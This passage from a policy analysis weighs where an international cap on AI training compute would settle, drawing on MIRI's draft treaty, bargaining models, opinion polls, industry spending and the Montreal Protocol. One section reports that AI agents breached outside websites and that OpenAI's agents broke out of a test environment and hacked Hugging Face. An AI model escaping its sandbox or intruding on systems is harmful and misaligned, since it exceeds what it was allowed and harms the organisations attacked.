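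This argument supports a margin but doesn't determine its size. MIRI admits that its figure of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available before the agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its numbers best guesses, included to make the text feel more concrete. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* kept the ceiling at 10^24.

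One argument for a higher cap is that violations would be easier to catch. Inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 one. MIRI gave this little weight, but a reader of its LessWrong post thought it should be central. The reader thought 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the reader thought a plan shouldn't depend on one.

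### Preventing superintelligence or preventing progress

MIRI wants a ceiling to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It doesn't consider today's models that dangerous and hopes the dangerous level is higher, so in principle it could accept a ceiling above the current frontier. It asks for a lower one because it doesn't know how far away the dangerous level is.

Other people might want to prevent the development of any model more capable than those that already exist. They would need a cap below the current frontier even if they knew exactly where the danger began, because with better methods, a new training run could use the same amount of compute and produce a more capable model.

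In negotiations, a government that shared MIRI's aim might accept a higher ceiling if researchers found a reliable way to predict dangerous capabilities. That discovery would not sway a government that wanted to stop progress altogether, so its rival would have to offer it something else in exchange for a higher ceiling.

MIRI's example of someone with the second aim is a person worried about job losses, since even small improvements in AI could affect many jobs. This worry is common in the United States. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May 2026 and found that 65 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 18 per cent expected it to increase them. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* cites a Bentley University and Gallup finding that nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,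 oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65 per cent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

Voters worried about their jobs might support a slowdown, but a cap on training would not stop employers from replacing workers with existing models. Rules on how companies use AI would address these voters' concern more directly than a lower cap would.

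### Incidents and opinion polls

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that AI agents from major technology companies breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies in 2026. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

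Incidents like these make it easier to argue that current models are close to being dangerous. But developers had already trained the models involved, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models. A lower ceiling would therefore do nothing about those systems, though it would make more capable successors less likely.

The Associated Press–NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, using a panel that represents the population. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points and says the question was about AI development in the United States. Majorities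 of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was too fast.

Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February, and YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May. Both polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, so most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. The pollsters gave respondents different options (Pew included "not sure", which 16 per cent chose), so small differences between these results mean little.

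The polls provide almost no evidence about where to set a cap, because people were judging the speed of development and a cap limits the amount of compute. Someone who answered "too fast" might be satisfied with slower growth, a halt at the current frontier or a return to smaller training runs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits a cap above the frontier at least as well as one below it. The polls also covered only Americans, and the other government in these talks would be China's.

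The polls also don't give a negotiator much of the commitment that Schelling described, which depends on the public knowing which concession to punish. An American negotiator could plausibly say that voters wanted a slowdown, but not that they would reject a cap of 10^25 FLOP and accept one of 10^24.

### What the leader would lose

A cap below the frontier would ban companies from repeating training runs that they had already done legally. MIRI's draft makes this easier to accept by exempting existing models, so companies could keep selling their best models and nobody would have to prove that they had deleted the weights. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

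The worked example from bargaining theory shows why loss aversion could matter. In it, the leader gains x − 25 from a ceiling of 10^x FLOP and nothing without an agreement. The frontier is at x = 26.7, and a loss-averse leader counts every step below it double.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | x | Leader's gain, losses at ordinary weight | Leader's gain, losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 (current frontier) | 26.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
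| 10^26 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5×10^25 (rival's largest run) | 25.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 10^24 | 24.0 | −1.0 | −3.7 |

If the leader counts losses double, it would prefer no agreement to a ceiling at the rival's level. If it can keep its existing models, it might feel that it is giving up only future runs and count the loss at its ordinary weight. The same ceiling would then leave it better off than no agreement. In this example, exempting existing models could therefore make agreement possible on some ceilings below the frontier, but not on 10^24, which the leader rejects whichever way it weighs losses.

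### Whether a trailing state would want less

One might expect a state that is behind to want the lowest ceiling it could get, to limit the leader. If its largest run used 5×10^25 FLOP and the leader's used 5×10^26, a ceiling of 5×10^25 would still allow it runs as large as any it had done, while the leader would have to cut the size of new runs tenfold.

But the exemption that reassures the leader also preserves its advantage. The next table shows the largest model, by training compute, that each of the same two states could have.

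| Ceiling (FLOP) | Existing models above the ceiling | Leader's largest model (FLOP) | Rival's largest model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | None | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26, once it has caught up |
| 5×10^25 | Stay in use | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| 5×10^25 | Withdrawn | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| 10^24 | Stay in use | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 |
| 10^24 | Withdrawn | 10^24 | 10^24 |

If existing models stay in use, a ceiling below the frontier works like a freeze that holds each country's models at their current level. The leader keeps a model that the rival isn't allowed to match, perhaps for decades, so MIRI's exemption for existing models would preserve some of the American lead. A rival that wanted equality would do better with a ceiling at the frontier. It might also accept a lower ceiling if the leader gave it access to the largest models or withdrew them, though withdrawal would be hard to verify.

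In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (*alesziegler's quick takes*), alesziegler argues that Chinese leaders might accept a ceiling on capabilities that was equal for both countries, but probably not one that left China below the United States. China has caught up in many other technologies, so its leaders have little reason to accept second place. This is one commenter's opinion, but it fits the Soviet Union's refusal of a freeze in 1964 and Pakistan's refusal to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material.

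The rival may also gain less from a cap below the frontier than one would expect from the compute figures. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A rival that expected to catch up that quickly under a cap at the frontier would have little reason to risk the talks by pushing for a lower one. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

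### Asking for less than you want

A negotiator who wanted a cap at the current frontier might open with 10^24 to make the frontier look like a compromise. Campaigners can have the same effect unintentionally. MIRI says its thresholds are negotiable, but it appears to want a ceiling that low, and the annotated treaty recommends against taking smaller steps first.

The tactic could easily miss its target. If one side opened with 10^24 FLOP and the other with 10^28, the midpoint in powers of ten would be 10^26, a fifth of the frontier in the example. The ordinary average would be about 5×10^27, ten times the frontier. For the midpoint in powers of ten to match the frontier, the other side would have to open with 2.5×10^29. Psychologists have also found that people's later judgements tend to shift towards the first figure they hear, an effect called anchoring. If that happened here, a low opening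 could lead to a ceiling below the one the negotiator wanted.

An opening offer also needs to be believable. A leader still training at 5×10^26 could hardly insist on a cap of 10^24, although a state with a record of warning about accidents might. Once a negotiator had moved from 10^24 to 10^25 and then 10^26, the other side would have little reason to think the next concession would be the last. The frontier might be the first level where the negotiator could credibly stop, but the other side could still press for a higher cap.

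An extreme opening proposal sometimes becomes the final agreement, as Reagan's zero option did in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States, so a party that is ahead can accept a limit below the existing level, even if it gives up more than its rival. But zero was a unique number and set the same limit for both sides, and NATO had deployed its own missiles since the proposal, which made failing to agree worse for the Soviet Union. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is not as simple as zero.

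### Where a lower ceiling would stop

Parties that go below the frontier have several numbers to choose from: 10^26 and 10^25, which already appear in laws; the size of the rival's largest run; and MIRI's 10^24. The argument for a margin doesn't favour any of these, because a lower ceiling is always safer. A leader that accepted 10^26 for the sake of safety would struggle to explain why it wouldn't accept 10^25.

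Verification is one reason not to set the ceiling below 10^24 FLOP. Running at full speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 to reach 10^23, so a much lower ceiling would be easy to break without inspectors noticing. MIRI admits that even groups of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. This argument doesn't help a negotiator trying to bring the ceiling down from 10^26.

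Under a lower cap, the United States would also have to give up the most, and its government would be the hardest to persuade. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The laboratory evidence suggests that people are much less likely to settle on a prominent number when they can see who benefits from it, and the United States could easily see how much it would give up under a cap of 10^24.

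On balance, the bargaining evidence favours a cap at the frontier over a lower one, as long as governments value the outcomes roughly as they do in the worked example. Greater fear of a race wouldn't necessarily change this. If failing to agree became equally bad for both sides, each would accept a wider range of ceilings, but Nash's solution would stay at 10^26.5. If the leader alone became more afraid, the solution would fall. It would fall to 10^24 only if failing to agree were worth −5 to the leader and still worth 0 to the rival.

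Governments would have a stronger reason to choose a low ceiling if they came to believe that training at today's scale was dangerous even under an agreement. The leader would then have less reason to see smaller runs as a loss. A serious accident or better evidence about what the largest models can do could quickly change its view. But the two governments would still have to choose among 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, and they could no longer use the current frontier to decide.

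## What pushes the number above the current frontier

Pressure for a ceiling above the frontier comes mainly from companies that have paid for larger training runs and from the American government, which wants those companies to stay ahead of China. Countries that are behind have different complaints about a cap, but a higher number would resolve few of them.

### Capacity that companies have already bought

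Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own many of the data centres that AI developers use, and they also train models themselves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, most of which now goes on chips and data centres. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They also raised their spending plans for the whole year.

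| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres that year, about three times its total investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

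At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $10 billion, or 5 per cent of what the four companies spent in a single quarter. Companies will therefore soon be able to do runs well above the frontier, if they can't already.

This affects what they would count as a loss. If governments cap training at today's level, a company without the chips for a larger run gives up only the hope of one. A company that has bought the chips, signed electricity contracts and borrowed money can't undo those commitments, and its chips lose value every year. It will compare the cap with the run it had planned, and urge its government to do the same.

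Suppose again, as in the worked example from bargaining theory, that the leader gives double weight to every step below its reference point. This time, the reference point can be a training run it has planned but not started.

| Run from which the leader measures losses (FLOP) | Lowest ceiling the leader would accept | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 (completed) | 7×10^25 | 5×10^26 |
| 10^27 (planned) | 10^26 | 10^27 |
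| 2.5×10^27 (planned) | 1.6×10^26 | 1.3×10^27 |
| 10^28 (planned) | 3.2×10^26 | 1.8×10^27 |

If the leader plans a run of 10^27 FLOP, the Nash bargaining solution rises to 10^27. Larger plans move it less, because the rival has little left to give up, but they keep raising the lowest cap the leader would accept. A leader that had planned for 2.5×10^28 would gain nothing from a cap at the frontier. Governments have made allowances for such plans before. At Vladivostok in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for multiple-warhead missiles close to the number the United States planned to build.

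Capital spending overstates the pressure, though. Many of the new chips will run finished models for customers, which a cap on the size of a training run wouldn't prevent. Investors are uneasy about the cost. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value after announcing their third-quarter results, and that only Microsoft still had positive cash flow. Some shareholders might welcome a limit that applied to every competitor. Lenders might be less keen, since Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026 and have to repay them out of future sales.

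### The American wish to stay ahead

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for slower development the day after it appeared, saying that slowing down could cost the United States its technological lead, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. On 14 September he wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, as ANI's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* reported.

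Nobody had offered Trump a ceiling in FLOP, so his remarks don't show which number he would refuse. But a government with this outlook would judge any ceiling by its effect on the American lead. In the earlier example of a tenfold lead and fourfold yearly growth, a common ceiling at the leader's current level ends the lead after 20 months. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the leader keeps its full lead for 20 months and part of it for another 20.

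Headroom would therefore only delay the loss of the lead, but a politician might accept a delay that lasts until the end of their term. If the frontier is about 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, a cap of 3×10^28 would not bind until about January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

Even Amodei's proposal, the best-known American one for slowing down, treats a lead over China as a condition. He thinks the United States can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, according to a timeline of the dispute by the South Korean news site OhmyNews. To protect the lead, he wanted to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and the use of rented chips abroad. He thought this could increase the lead considerably within three to five years.

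### What Beijing objected to

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he said that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves, and called for all countries to take part through the United Nations. He also acknowledged the risks in that answer, which the Chinese news site Guancha reproduced, saying that faster progress made it more important to regulate precisely and to improve safeguards against a loss of control.

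The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". In an article published the same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained that some countries were using talk of national security to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider. In late August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had already said that before any substantive talks, the United States must prove that its own AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)).

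Most of these complaints are about the terms Americans proposed for slowing down, particularly the chip controls and the aim of staying ahead. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that the two sides disagreed about who should define the safety rules, not about whether safety mattered.

A common cap at the leader's level would answer part of the Chinese objection, because China would be allowed to train models as large as any American company had trained. Such a rule would be hard to describe as a plan to hold China back, unless China had no way to reach the cap.

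Chip export controls could make that true. The 5×10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needed 145,000 chips for 100 days, and a rival whose chips did a third as much work would need 435,000 for the same run. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips but could use them remotely until the US government tightened the rules in November 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese AI industry that is adapting to a shortage of compute. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in the KPBS report what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

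A rival that can't get enough chips to reach 5×10^26 FLOP has little reason to demand a higher ceiling, because raising the limit to 5×10^27 would help only the leader. The rival would do better to ask for chips.

The exception is a rival with less efficient training methods. If its methods are a year behind and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it needs 1.5×10^27 FLOP to match a model that the leader trained with 5×10^26. Such a rival could reasonably argue that an equal compute limit would hold it to a lower capability, and ask for a limit three times as high. But the leader could use the higher limit too, and would probably gain more from it.

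### Latecomers and the ozone treaty

Countries that have never trained a large model might object to a cap that other countries based on what they had already built. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). In September, Xi proposed a Chinese-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing economies, as Hsiao reported from a summit in New Delhi.

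Some of these countries may also want models that nobody else can switch off. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the US government has used export controls to decide who can use American models. He thinks other countries will hesitate to depend on systems they could suddenly lose access to.

Negotiators faced similar claims from latecomers when drafting the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each industrialised country had to keep its yearly consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, at or below its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay this schedule by ten years, as long as they stayed within 0.3 kilograms.

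Under that allowance, China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. Even so, neither joined at first, because they wanted help to pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to set up a fund for this purpose.

Article 2 also let an industrialised country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 production, if it had begun or ordered them before the treaty was signed and had provided for them in its laws before 1987. The negotiators wrote this clause with the Soviet Union in mind, since its five-year plan included new plants. The clause is a direct precedent for counting capacity that companies have paid for but not yet used.

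The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for a compute cap at the current frontier than for one above it. Its parties started from the existing level and tightened the limits later. They also used 1986 as the baseline year, and formal talks began only that December, so countries had little time to increase production to get a larger quota.

A common ceiling on training runs would let countries that are behind in AI train models as large as the leader's, so they would not need a higher one. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries less room, limiting them to 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person, far below what rich countries used. China and India's demand for a fund under that treaty suggests that countries behind in AI would ask for money, chips or access to existing models instead.

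A ten-year exemption would also be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because a single exempt country could train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build, while one country's extra CFCs added only a little to the worldwide total.

### Larger runs are easier to notice

Larger runs are easier for inspectors to notice, so governments that don't trust each other have some reason to prefer a higher ceiling. This argument mostly counts against very low ceilings, though. Any run above today's frontier would already need an enormous data centre, so doubling the limit wouldn't make violations much easier to detect.

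The practical case for a small margin is better. Developers can't predict the compute for a run exactly, because they may have to repeat work after hardware failures or train longer than they expected. A cap set at the size of the largest completed run would turn minor overruns into violations. A tolerance of 10 or 20 per cent would avoid this without changing the cap's purpose.

### What headroom would allow

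More headroom would permit the advance that the cap was meant to stop. Suppose the ceiling is 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the largest run so far. If runs grow fivefold a year, developers could carry on as before for 17 months. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a run at that ceiling after two years would be equivalent to a run of 4.5×10^28 FLOP with today's methods. That is 90 times the current frontier, compared with nine times under a cap set at the frontier.

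A cap set above the current frontier would restrain nobody at first, which could make governments more willing to sign and give inspectors time to practise. Those benefits might justify some extra growth if the parties then obeyed the cap. But by the time it began to restrain them, companies would have bought chips for still larger runs, and the leader would have the same reasons as before to ask for a higher cap.

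Any particular cap above the frontier would also be hard to justify. A negotiator who had accepted twice the largest run would struggle to explain why three times was too much. A cap at the largest planned run sounds more principled, but companies can exaggerate their plans, as Britain did with its battleships before the Washington conference.

The remaining options are round figures. A ceiling of 10^27, which two published proposals use, would be only twice a frontier of 5×10^26, so it could seem like a modest compromise. But the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the frontier may already be close to 10^27. In that case, the next power of ten, 10^28, would allow runs about ten times larger than any so far, and negotiators who wanted a little headroom would have no obvious number to choose.

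### Which pressures are stronger

In the United States, the pressures for a cap above the current frontier are clearly stronger for now. The companies and the president who want growth to continue would have to carry out the agreement and would lose the most from it. The case for a lower cap rests on researchers' warnings and on a public that wants slower development. The industry isn't united, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported Amodei. But like the public, they favored a slower pace, and a developer can go more slowly and still exceed today's frontier.

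China has good reason to resist a limit that would keep it below the United States, but a higher common ceiling would mainly benefit whoever had more chips. Countries further behind would care even less about the exact number. In the worked example, when the ceiling rises from 5×10^26 to 10^27, the leader gains 0.3 and the rival loses 0.3, so the rival would want something in return. More access to chips would be an obvious request, but it is the concession American leaders seem least willing to make.

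American pressure could therefore lead to no cap instead of a higher one. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, the technology policy researcher Bharath Reddy expects the two governments to cooperate on incident reporting, common testing methods and perhaps controls on who can use the most dangerous models. They could do all of this without agreeing on a cap.
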